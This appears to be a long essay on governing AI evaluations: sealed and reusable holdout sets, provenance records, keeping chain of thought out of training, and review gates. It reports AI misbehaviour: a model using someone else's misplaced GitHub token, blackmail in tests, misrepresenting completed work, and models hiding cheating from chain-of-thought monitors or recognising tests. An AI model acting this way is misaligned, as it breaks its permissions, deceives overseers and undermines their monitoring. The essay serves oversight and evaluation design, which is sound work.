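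*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a much simpler system with the same problem. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It would have scored perfectly on every test with the coin in its usual place, so testing more training snapshots, or more levels of the same kind, would not have revealed the problem.

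Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment disputed the description. They replied that most of their testing was an adaptive search for inputs that made the model behave badly, so there was no fixed set of cases to memorise. They also said they had not tried to train away every problem. For example, they made no targeted fix when the model resorted to blackmail in tests, because the only one available was training data closely resembling the test, which they considered unacceptably narrow. They expected that a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception in some earlier snapshot. One researcher conceded that adaptive testing does not remove the difficulty, since a developer can also keep revising a model until its best testers stop finding anything. Another said that they had not deliberately held back any evaluation until the end, though they gave less weight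 to those that had heavily informed training.

nostalgebraist seems right about what a pass can prove. How much this weakened the evidence about Claude 4 depends on how hard the team had iterated, and a reader of the card could not tell. (The researchers said not very hard, and that they had never meant the assessment as a safety case, a structured argument that the model was safe enough to release.)

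The best reply to the argument is evidence that wasn't used to steer training, such as fresh tests, tests by outsiders and observations of real use. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 draws on tests by AISI and Andon Labs, and on hundreds of observations from staff who used snapshots of the model in their daily work. In one of these observations, the model needed access to GitHub, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. An older Claude model also screened about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code and found occasional similar incidents, but nothing worse.

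Evidence from real use can be hard to interpret. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on conversations that users had rated or that harm classifiers had flagged, and found that the new model misrepresented its completed work more often. It then took problematic conversations from two other Claude models and had each Opus model regenerate the replies five times. In this second comparison, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work less often. Both findings could be true, since they come from different conversations. The second result may be biased, because a model that stops to ask a question often produces nothing to score. Anthropic also had not fully validated the automated judgements.

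A pilot also stops being an independent test of a model once the developer uses its findings to train that model.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence about whether a model would subvert its developer. The developer must be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong testing suggests no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim most directly addresses nostalgebraist's worry, because investigators can examine what training rewarded without relying on the finished model's test behavior.

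Evaluation results may influence training more as developers add checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This should catch more problems early. But the training team also learns something about the tests from each failed review, so the final review needs some tests that the team hasn't seen.

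### Sealed tests and rationed answers

Nostalgebraist wanted developers to run held-out evaluations only on the final checkpoint, as a condition of release. But if the model fails one, the developer will try to fix the model, and that evaluation will then have guided training too.

One way round this is to write several sealed sets. The honesty team could commission 900 situations, work with 225 and lock away the rest as three sets of 225. If a candidate fails the first set, the team may open it and learn from it, and the next candidate is tested on the second. Each extra attempt still makes a false pass more likely. A dishonest model with a 10% chance of passing any one set has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

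Writing the sets takes four times as much work, and the team trains without knowing about failures that the sealed sets would have revealed. Small sets also give imprecise scores. The difference between two scores near 90%, each from 225 situations, has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a drop from 94% on the working set to 90% on a sealed one could easily be chance. And if the same people write every set in the same style, sealing doesn't protect against the problem with the coin. Someone else should write at least one sealed set and vary what the working set keeps constant.

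*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) bases its framework on the one-time pad, a cipher whose key must not be used twice. Its results for 2026 show how little data a fresh test can yield. On prediction tasks in physics, Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% with a standard error of 27.2 points, which is what two correct answers out of three would give. In three other fields it scored 100% with a standard error of zero, which the usual formula gives whenever every answer is correct, however few answers there are.

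Limiting how often people consult a test matters even if they see only the scores. For example, an engineer could take a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. She submits 101 sets of random answers and receives a score for each. She then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question. On average, the combined answers score about 60%, though she would still score 50% on new questions.

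A developer can limit what the training team learns about a test by letting the team request results only a few times, or by reporting a pass or fail instead of a percentage. Withholding transcripts protects the test further, but someone still has to read them to find broken tasks and cheating. This reader should be from outside the training team and should report faults in the test without describing the situations it contains.

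The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), allows more questions by controlling the answers. Applied to the honesty test, it would work roughly like this:

1. The team tests checkpoints on the working set as often as it likes. Only a program can open the holdout.
2. When the team asks for validation, the program scores the checkpoint on both sets and compares the results.
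3. If the difference is within a tolerance, which the program blurs with a little random noise, it returns the working score. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer retires the holdout.

With a tolerance of 2 points, an analyst whose checkpoint scores 93% on the working set and 92% on the holdout gets the answer "93%". If the scores are 93% and 86%, the answer might be "86.4%". For a related method in the same paper, the guarantee depends on how short a description of the whole exchange between analyst and holdout can be. A long series of answers that amount to "no difference" can be described briefly, so it gives the analyst very little information to overfit to.

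With the method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the amount of data needed for this protection grows with the square root of the number of questions. No computationally efficient method can do much better for arbitrary statistical questions. A hundred times as many questions need about ten times as much data. With exact scores, as in the true-or-false example, the same increase in questions would require a hundred times as much data to hold the engineer to the same 60%.

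This works well for a test with thousands of cheap prompts but poorly for the invented dangerous-capability test. Two sets of 200 runs with a true pass rate of 45% would differ by more than 3 points over half the time by chance alone, so the program would keep using up its budget on noise. For expensive agent tasks, a sealed set that the developer uses once is probably better. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method in between, in which scientists form hypotheses on one dataset and confirm them on a protected one before publication. The mathematics also holds only if both sets are random samples from the situations that matter, and a developer can seldom be sure of that.

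### Counting the uses

None of these limits works unless someone keeps count. The provenance record for each test can include a short history of its use, which for the invented developer might look like this:

| Test | Times consulted | What the training team saw | Training changes that followed | What a good score can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, working set | 41 | Scores and transcripts | 6 | Progress on known failures |
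| Honesty, sealed set A | 1 | Pass or fail | 0 | The claim at release |
| Dangerous capability | 20 | Scores | 0 | The threshold decision, labelled as the highest of 20 |
| Staff pilot | Weekly | Written reports | 2 | Less each time the team trains on a report |

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score counts as using the test to steer training, even if nobody edits the training data. So does giving the test files to an AI agent that writes training examples. The count of these uses should carry over from one model to the next, since a test that shaped the last three training recipes is no longer an independent check on the fourth.

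The PROV notation can hold the same history:

```
activity(change-6)
used(change-6, honesty-score-40, -)
used(change-6, checkpoint-6, -)
wasGeneratedBy(checkpoint-7, change-6, -)
```

Before anyone cites the honesty test to support a claim about checkpoint 7, a script can check for a path like this one from an earlier honesty score to the checkpoint. If it finds one, the claim needs other evidence.

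Outsiders could use such records too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will get training checkpoints, evaluation results and records of training interventions. If the records are complete, someone with all three could work out which tests had influenced which checkpoint.

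### Signals kept out of training

The strictest remedy is to bar a signal from training, and the main candidate is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may reveal things that training rewards a model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model might learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would register an improvement either way.

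OpenAI published early guidelines on this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. Automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The drawback is that a grader shown only the final work will sometimes reward a run whose reasoning openly described a cheat.

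Separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic noticed. The record should therefore include the actual inputs to each grader, since a policy document shows only the intended ones.

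A signal can influence training even if no grader receives it. Under the same OpenAI guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. It is sensible to stop a run in which the model repeatedly remarks that it is in a test. But if the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and tries again until the remarks become rare, it selects for models that don't make them, some of which may still recognise the test. The history of use should therefore record each block and restart.

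Protecting the chain of thought also does not guarantee that it will stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The paper calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought. A developer that relies on this kind of monitoring would have to check how informative the chain of thought still is for each new model.

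## Deciding who must approve before a result changes anything

Review gates settle in advance what evidence each use of a result needs, who examines that evidence and who can approve that use. In the invented dangerous-capability test, two people have read all 90 passes and rejected 14. The engineer who ran the test thinks she knows what the remaining evidence shows, but nobody has settled whose judgement counts, so she can't order stronger safeguards and the product team can't ignore her.

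### Five status tags

A status tag is a label on a result that shows how far people have checked it and what they may use it for. The invented developer uses five:

| Tag | Meaning | Who may apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The harness has produced a score, and nobody has read the runs | The harness, automatically |
| Checked | Someone has done the reading and recalculation that the registered plan requires | A reviewer who neither ran the test nor trained the model |
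| Accepted for a named claim | The result is good enough for one written claim | The approver for that use |
| Disputed | Someone has given a written reason to doubt the result | Anyone who can see the record |
| Withdrawn | Nobody may rely on the result any longer | The evaluator, the reviewer or the approver, with a reason |

An "accepted" tag is meaningful only if it names the claim that the result was accepted to support. A score may be good enough to support "checkpoint 7 needs the stronger safeguards" but not "checkpoint 7 is more dangerous than checkpoint 6", which also requires a sound score for checkpoint 6 from the same harness. If the tag doesn't name the claim, people will assume that approval of the first claim covers the second.

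Only a designated person can raise a result's status, but anyone can dispute it. This is safer than the reverse, but it can be abused. A product manager who dislikes the 45% result could dispute it every week to keep safeguards from being added. To prevent this, disputes in the invented scheme block public claims and steps that relax safeguards, but not steps that add them. The approver must answer each dispute in writing within five working days, and whoever produced the result can't close the dispute.

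Withdrawal is permanent. If the team corrects a withdrawn score, the new score gets its own entry and starts as raw.

Anything that people or AI systems derive from a result takes the lowest tag among its sources. The sentence in the hypothetical weekly summary came from a raw pass rate, so it is raw too, even if an executive has read and liked it. A script can enforce this rule by following the derivation links in the provenance record, and can block the build of a system card that contains a sentence without an accepted source. The script can't reliably detect exaggeration, so a person still has to compare each sentence with its source.

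### One gate for each use

How much checking a result needs depends on what happens if it is wrong and whether anyone can undo the damage. The invented developer's gates look like this:

| Use | Minimum evidence | Reviewer | Approver | Permitted automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training change | A raw result, if the team keeps the earlier checkpoint and logs the change; otherwise a checked one | A colleague, who samples the log each week | Training lead, who can approve a class of changes in advance | An AI system may make changes of an approved class and reverse them. It may not edit the test or the scorer |
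| Threshold decision | To add safeguards: a raw result. To declare the model below the threshold: a checked result from the strongest credible set-up, with every run that could change the answer read | A critic from outside the evaluation team, with access to the transcripts | Safety officer | Software may switch safeguards on. Only a person may switch them off |
| Release | Results accepted for the release checkpoint, at least one from a test that did not steer training, and a list of open disputes | The critic and a specialist in each risk area | Chief executive and safety officer, both; also the board if the developer publishes the weights | Software may block a release with missing approvals. It may not approve one |
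| Public claim | A result accepted for the exact sentence, with its sample size and test conditions | Someone who did not write the sentence and traces it back to the transcripts | The document's owner and the safety officer | An AI system may draft the sentence and flag weak sources. It may not publish |

The threshold row has two standards because wrongly clearing a model is the worse mistake. Waiting for a full review before adding safeguards could leave a dangerous model without them for several weeks.

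Approval for one use of a result doesn't cover another, even if the number hasn't changed. The hypothetical result might first be used to justify safeguards. Adding it to the system card, where readers will compare it with other companies' scores, would then need separate approval.

Training has the loosest review gate, and many small decisions add up there. After an AI system makes 300 changes, each reversible on its own, nobody may know how to restore the model to an earlier condition without losing months of work. The training lead should therefore limit how many changes the system may make, or how much computing time it may use, before a person reviews the whole series.

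### Evaluator, critic and decider

The evaluator produces the result, the critic looks for reasons to doubt it, and the decider weighs the remaining evidence against the downsides of acting. No one can do more than one of these jobs on the same result. An evaluator who has spent three weeks building a test is poorly placed to notice that it measures the wrong thing, and having promised a launch date makes it hard for a decider to judge whether 14 passes were legitimate. People can do different jobs on different results, which helps a small company.

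*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for safety cases. Developers use one set of tools to build the case. Government bodies or accredited third parties use another to check whether the case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. A registry then stores the verified versions. These reviewers work outside the company, so they are more independent than a colleague from another team, though a colleague can usually see more and start sooner.

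The separation only works if each person can refuse something:

- The evaluator can refuse to run a test outside the registered plan, or to sign a summary that misstates the result.
- The critic can refuse to mark a result as checked, and can demand any transcript, prompt or version of the scorer.
- The decider can refuse to decide on incomplete evidence, and can refuse the release. The decider can't edit the score.

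The invented developer lets the critic put a decision on hold but not veto it. The critic's objection stops the decision until the decider answers it in writing, and for a release the decider can override it only with the board's agreement. A veto would guarantee that nobody ignores the critic, but it would also make the critic the real decider, responsible for weighing benefits and costs that have little to do with whether the evidence is sound. The pressure that executives now face would then move to the critic. Under a hold, a determined company can still go ahead, but several people will have put their names to the override.

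Reporting lines can weaken approval rules even if the written policy stays the same. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report, denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. If they do, their manager's main responsibility is safety, which matters more than whether they form a single team.

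### How Anthropic decided on Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, different people handled the testing, the review and the final decision. Its biology team, its cyber team and a new team called Takeoff Intel tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critical review of the report. Both documents went to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's policy on catastrophic risk, and these two decided which safeguards the model required. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results.

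This arrangement gave the decision-makers the criticism along with the conclusion, which is a strength. But as Anthropic describes it, the stress-testing team gave feedback and had no power to delay the decision.

The standard of proof was a bigger weakness. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached its higher threshold for automated AI research. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so the remaining evidence was the staff survey and the qualitative impressions described earlier. On one task, however, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one, and some of the staff surveyed thought that with a powerful enough harness it might already be close to the threshold.

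Under version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The CEO and the officer concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, so the rule never applied. This is a general problem with such rules, because whoever applies them also judges whether a case is in doubt. The practical difference here was probably small, since Anthropic already had the security measures that the higher threshold required and prepared a report on sabotage risk to meet the other requirement.

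### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy less than three weeks after it published the Opus 4.6 system card. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and the company has revised it four times since. The table compares the old procedure with the one in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body that oversees some of the company's decisions.

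| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When a full assessment happens | When a model is notably more capable, or after six months of improvements | Every three to six months, in a Risk Report; a separate analysis when a significantly more capable model goes public |
| Internal criticism | Mainly to improve later assessments, though probably before the decision if the stakes were high | Before the decision |
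| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two |
| Board and Trust | Learned of a decision to deploy before it went ahead | Learn of the decision promptly after approval; must approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Evidence does not rule out a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | No general rule |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures or restrict deployment and training | A commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations, though Anthropic may pause at any time |

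(A marginal risk argument is one that relies on how little the company's models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose.)

Some of these changes strengthen the gates. Critics now routinely comment before the decision, and the CEO and the officer receive their feedback with the report. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can choose who receives their complaint, and the options include an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Under the old policy, anonymous complaints went to the officer, who also interpreted the policy and approved deployments. In April, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report.

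The release decision has become less constrained. Under the current text, the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments, so thezvi goes a little too far in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by complaining that version 3.0 contains no gate before deployment. But the policy no longer specifies when the officer should refuse, so thezvi's stronger objection is that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

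Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, were also negative at first but became more favourable on closer reading. They thought it better to be open about real constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow, and they valued the Risk Reports. As an easy improvement, they suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a set level of capability. This would restore a gate triggered by the model itself. Under the current policy, the board's approval is needed only if the company's argument relies on marginal risk, so executives can avoid needing it by arguing another way.

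### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates recommending safeguards from deciding on them. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group's options include approving deployment and asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

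According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), the group receives a Capabilities Report, in which staff compile the test results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. Whether the model has reached a threshold is then a judgement based on all the evidence and on how robust the methods were.

OpenAI uses judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but fixes much of what follows in advance. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The advantage over leaving both steps open is that leaders who accept that a model is dangerous can't then negotiate over whether that matters, though they can still argue over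 whether it has crossed the threshold.

A rule that takes effect when a crossing is confirmed also doesn't settle what to do while the evidence is preliminary. OpenAI faced this in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, which the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said that this evidence and a separate security incident had added urgency to OpenAI's work on safeguards at every stage of training. Under the invented developer's gates, a raw result would have been enough to impose interim restrictions, and the argument about whether the model had crossed the threshold could have come later.

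Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's equivalent also set out procedures, which Samadi says include capability levels, early-warning evaluations, safety cases, deeper assessments, mitigations and deployment decisions. Early-warning evaluations are useful in any review gate because a warning well before a model reaches the dangerous level gives reviewers time to examine a doubtful result before anything depends on it.

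### Writing the rule before the result

Besides saying how to count doubtful runs, the registered plan should fix what the approvers will do with each possible outcome. The invented developer wrote this into plan 41 before the first run:

> The threshold is met if the observed pass rate is at least 40% under every treatment of doubtful runs that this plan allows. It is not met if the rate is below 40% under every such treatment and the critic has no open objection. Any other case requires acting as though the threshold is met and testing again within 30 days.

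The last sentence matters most because results near a threshold are often inconclusive. Without a default, an inconclusive result usually changes nothing, and for a new model that may mean a launch with the existing safeguards.

The right default depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. Suppose that adding unnecessary safeguards costs A, that omitting necessary ones costs B, and that P is the chance that the model is dangerous enough to need them. Adding them is better on average when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × A, which means when

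P > A / (A + B)

If omitting needed safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that they are needed is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, which might suit a claim about which of two models writes better spreadsheets. Nobody can measure precisely how bad each mistake is, which is a reason to debate the ratio in advance, while nobody knows which ratio would permit the launch.

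The rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. Plan 41 uses only the observed score, so 79 undisputed passes out of 200 would clear the model. A stricter rule might clear it only if the whole 95% interval lay below 40%, which would require at most 66 passes (33%) in 200 runs. A model that scored 35% would get the stronger safeguards only under the stricter rule, even though both rules use the same threshold.

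OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o shows why setting thresholds in advance matters in close cases. Samadi recounts that OpenAI registered its persuasion thresholds before the assessment. The model's voice mode was rated low risk, while its text mode "marginally" crossed from low into medium. If the thresholds could still have been changed, it would have been easy to round the marginal result down to low.

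In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in its policy, because such tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It admitted that it had already replaced the autonomy tests named in its first policy without amending the policy, and it thought the new tests were better. These are good reasons not to name tests years ahead, but they are weak arguments against writing a rule a week before a particular test.

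People will still sometimes need to change a rule, often because its definitions are flawed. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold had proven difficult to apply. Each change may have been an improvement, but a developer that rewords a threshold as its models approach it should also report where they stand under the old wording. In the invented scheme, the critic must approve any change to a plan, and if the results are already in, the decision record gives the outcome under both versions of the plan.

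A deeper objection is that strict rules create pressure on the measurements that trigger them. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been very costly. The argument seems right, and it also applies to the invented 40%. Removing the rule moves the pressure to the final decision, where it may be harder to see. Keeping the rule and having people who aren't responsible for the launch do the measurement at least produces a record of the result, even if somebody wanted to avoid it.

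An approval rule cannot bind a company that is free to rewrite it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though people easily got the impression that the company had committed itself irrevocably. Writing the rule down in advance still makes any departure from it visible and obliges somebody to explain it.

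### A decision record

A decision record is a dated file of the evidence, reasoning, objections and approvals behind a decision. It should contain:

- the decision, and the exact claim it relies on
- the rule, with proof that it is older than the results
- the evidence, including results that point the other way, with their status tags and links to the provenance records
- the argument that connects the evidence to the claim
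- each objection with its answer, and any dissent in the dissenter's own words
- the people involved, what each of them examined, and what AI systems contributed
- what would reopen the decision, and a date for looking at it again.

People most often leave out the argument, which Lee and colleagues define as the bridge between the evidence and the claim. A reader who sees only the evidence ("the model passed 84 runs") and the claim ("the model needs stronger safeguards") can't tell whether the company followed its rule.

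Here is a record for the invented evaluation, with invented names. After the readers rejected 14 passes, the team repaired the nine tasks that a leftover file had spoiled and ran them again. The other five had a loophole in the scorer, and the team could not repair them before the decision was due.

| Entry | Decision 17, 12 March |
|---|---|
| Decision | Checkpoint 7 gets the stronger safeguards from today |
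| Claim | Under the rule in plan 41, we must act as though checkpoint 7 meets the 40% threshold |
| Rule | Registered on 24 February, before the first run. If the permitted treatments fall on both sides of 40%, act as though the threshold is met |
| Evidence | 200 scored runs and 90 recorded passes, of which two readers confirmed 76. The model solved three of the nine repaired tasks. The total is 79 passes (39.5%) if the five others count as failures and 84 (42%) if they count as passes |
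| Argument | The two totals fall on different sides of 40%, so the default applies |
| Status | Checked by Iyer on 10 March. Accepted by Hale for this claim only |
| Objection | Brandt, critic: the readers examined only 40 of the 110 failures. Answer: a wrongly failed run could only raise the score, so the decision would be the same |
| Dissent | Costa, product lead: "All five passes exploited our own scorer. I would count them as failures, which puts the model below the threshold. These safeguards will turn away legitimate researchers." |
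| Reply | Hale, safety officer: Costa may be right about the five. We agreed before the test to lean towards safeguards, and repairing the tasks will settle the question |
| AI systems | Model C graded the runs. The summary model drafted the evidence entry, and Iyer compared it with the transcripts |
| Reopen | When the five tasks are repaired, and no later than 11 April |

Brandt's objection identified a real gap, but the decision didn't have to wait because filling that gap could not have changed the outcome. Costa's dissent disputes the outcome, and the record shows what would prove Costa right. The model reaches the threshold of 80 passes if it solves at least one of the five repaired tasks. If it solves none, Costa was right, and the developer can remove the safeguards once the critic's objection about the unread failures is closed.

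The dissent also limits what the company can later claim. The record doesn't support saying in the next system card that the model "clearly exceeded" the threshold, only something much weaker.

### Approvals that check nothing

A reviewer's approval is useful only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad result. Suppose 80% of the results that reach a reviewer are sound. A reviewer who sees only a one-page summary approves 95% of the sound results and 90% of the faulty ones, because a summary rarely shows what went wrong. That reviewer's approval raises the chance that a result is sound from 80% to only 81%. If another reviewer reads the transcripts and approves 95% of the sound results but only 30% of the faulty ones, an approval raises the chance to 93%. The record should state what each reviewer examined, because the two approvals otherwise look the same in the file.

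Summaries are especially likely to mislead when they contain a category. Samadi observes that the GPT-4o card's label, "Medium", can get passed on more easily than its qualification, "marginally". An approver who receives only the label can't know that the result was close, or that the voice and text results differed. In the invented case, an approver who saw only "45%, above threshold" would have made the same decision as Hale, but would have accepted a much stronger claim than the evidence supports and had no reason to set a date for reopening the decision.

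Reviewers who can't block anything may do excellent work that has no effect. A critic whose objections never delay a decision will eventually raise only small ones or read less closely. The invented developer can watch for this by counting how often a review changes a decision, a claim or a test. If none of 50 reviews has changed anything, either the evaluators are remarkably good or the gate isn't working. To find out which, the critic can plant a few faulty results, such as a pass rate with its failed runs removed, and check whether the reviewers stop them before anyone acts on them.

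Finally, a company can ask for approval too late. By the morning of a launch, customers have signed contracts and journalists have the announcement, so acting on a reviewer's objection is much more disruptive than rechecking a result. Anthropic's old policy had a mild form of this weakness because, by default, the company used feedback to improve future assessments rather than to inform the current decision. For Opus 4.6, however, the criticism did reach the decision-makers in time. In the invented scheme, the release software won't load the model onto public servers without the approvals. If someone bypasses it and signs afterwards, the log records a breach, and the late signature doesn't count as an approval.

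## The cost of review and how to keep fast feedback

Even after a developer settles who must approve what, it may have nobody with time to read the transcripts. The hypothetical developer has three reviewers for forty evaluation results a week, so it has to choose which to review before anyone uses them, which to review later, and which to leave unreviewed.

### Fast feedback and slow review

If an engineer adds a faulty batch of training data on Monday and an automated honesty test runs that night, the team can see the drop in score on Tuesday morning and loses one day of training. If the score had to wait a week for a reviewer, the team would lose a week and would probably have made other changes on top of the faulty data. Automation also lets the developer test every checkpoint instead of every fifth one, which makes it easier to find the change that caused a problem. Delay makes results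 less useful too, because even a flawless review of a checkpoint is little help once the team has moved on to a later one.

The case for slower review is that a person reading the transcripts can find a faulty scorer, whereas more automated runs only repeat its mistakes. Review also records who examined what, which readers will want to know if a published claim turns out to be wrong.

Researchers compiling systematic reviews of scientific literature face a similar choice. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, cite a test in which a language model screened titles and abstracts without missing any study that belonged in the review, and would have cut the workload by 65% to 85%. They also cite evidence that language models' summaries of research were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations. Their proposed guidelines keep AI steps reversible and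 require stricter human checks as the consequences grow. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, similarly propose evaluating more capable and riskier AI systems in more depth. Both proposals are sensible, but neither includes a trial showing that the extra checks are applied where they are most needed.

Fast feedback suits decisions that a team makes often and can easily undo, especially if other tests will soon reveal a mistake. Releases, public claims and decisions that a model is below a danger threshold are better suited to slow review, because a mistake in them can stay hidden for months. A team still shouldn't wait for a full review before adding safeguards.

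The human reading is the only slow step, so a team has no reason to skip the provenance record for a result it wants to use today. Without that record, nobody can review the result later.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to review a result when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong in a way that matters, d is the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, L is the loss the developer avoids by catching it now, and C is the cost of staff time and delay. With invented figures, the rule gives opposite answers for a small training change and a public safety claim:

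| | Reversible training change | Public safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that review catches it | 40% | 40% |
| Loss avoided | $5,000 of computing time | $2 million |
| Expected benefit of review | $200 | $40,000 |
| Staff time | 3 hours, $300 | 20 hours, $2,000 |
| Delay | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost of review | $2,300 | $12,000 |
| Answer | Don't review | Review |

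The 40% figure is based on some evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden defects in code written by an AI agent, and programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 (39%). Reviewers of evaluations may do better or worse. The other figures are guesses, and their errors can compound when the figures are multiplied together.

If the true chance of error, chance of detection and loss were all twice the guesses for the training change, the benefit of review would be eight times as high, at $1,600, which is still less than the cost. But if all three were half the guesses for the public claim, the benefit would fall to $5,000, and review would not be worthwhile under the rule. The rule is therefore less dependable for the more important decision. The loss is the hardest figure to estimate, since much of it may fall on people outside the company, and a company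 might not count that part.

Review breaks even when the loss it could prevent equals C / (p × d). For the public claim, that is $600,000. People who can't say whether a false safety claim would cost $1 million or $50 million may still agree that it would cost more than $600,000. For the training change, the figure is $57,500, far more than a day or two of computing time costs in this example.

The rule also leaves out the harm from rejecting sound results. And using one detection rate for every kind of error is risky, because the errors that automated checks miss are often hard for people to spot too. The developer should therefore require review for releases, public claims and decisions that clear a model, regardless of the calculated result, and use the rule to allocate the remaining review hours.

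### Forty results and three reviewers

Reviewing all forty invented results at three hours each would take 120 hours a week. The three reviewers have 35 hours each, or 105 in total. Sorting the results by their use reduces the work to about a fifth of that capacity:

| Results | Review | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 that support a release, a public claim or a decision to clear a model | Full review, 3 hours each | 12 |
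| 12 that steer larger training changes | Half an hour on the record, the scorer's version and a few transcripts | 6 |
| 24 others | Full review of a random 5%, or 1.2 a week on average | 3.6 |
| Total | | 21.6 |

If reviewers read a random 5% of the results and notice 40% of the errors in them, the audit catches only one error in fifty. The audit is meant to estimate how common errors are among results that nobody else reads, and at 5% it does this slowly. If about 62 audits over a year found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%. Auditing a quarter of the 24 results would take 18 hours a week instead of 3.6, but a year without finding an error would then lower that limit to between 2% and 3%. The developer has time for this, since the total would be only 36 hours a week.

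It shouldn't fill all 105 hours, though, because some results need far more than three hours. Two people reading the 90 passes in the dangerous-capability test, at ten minutes a transcript, would need 30 hours between them. Reviewers also have to answer disputes and label transcripts to calibrate the AI graders.

Reviewers also need slack because queues lengthen sharply near full capacity. The table shows the average wait before one of the three reviewers starts on a result. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which results arrive at random, reviews take three hours on average but vary widely, and the reviewers share one queue.

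| Full reviews requested per week | Share of capacity | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 28 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 91% | 9.8 |
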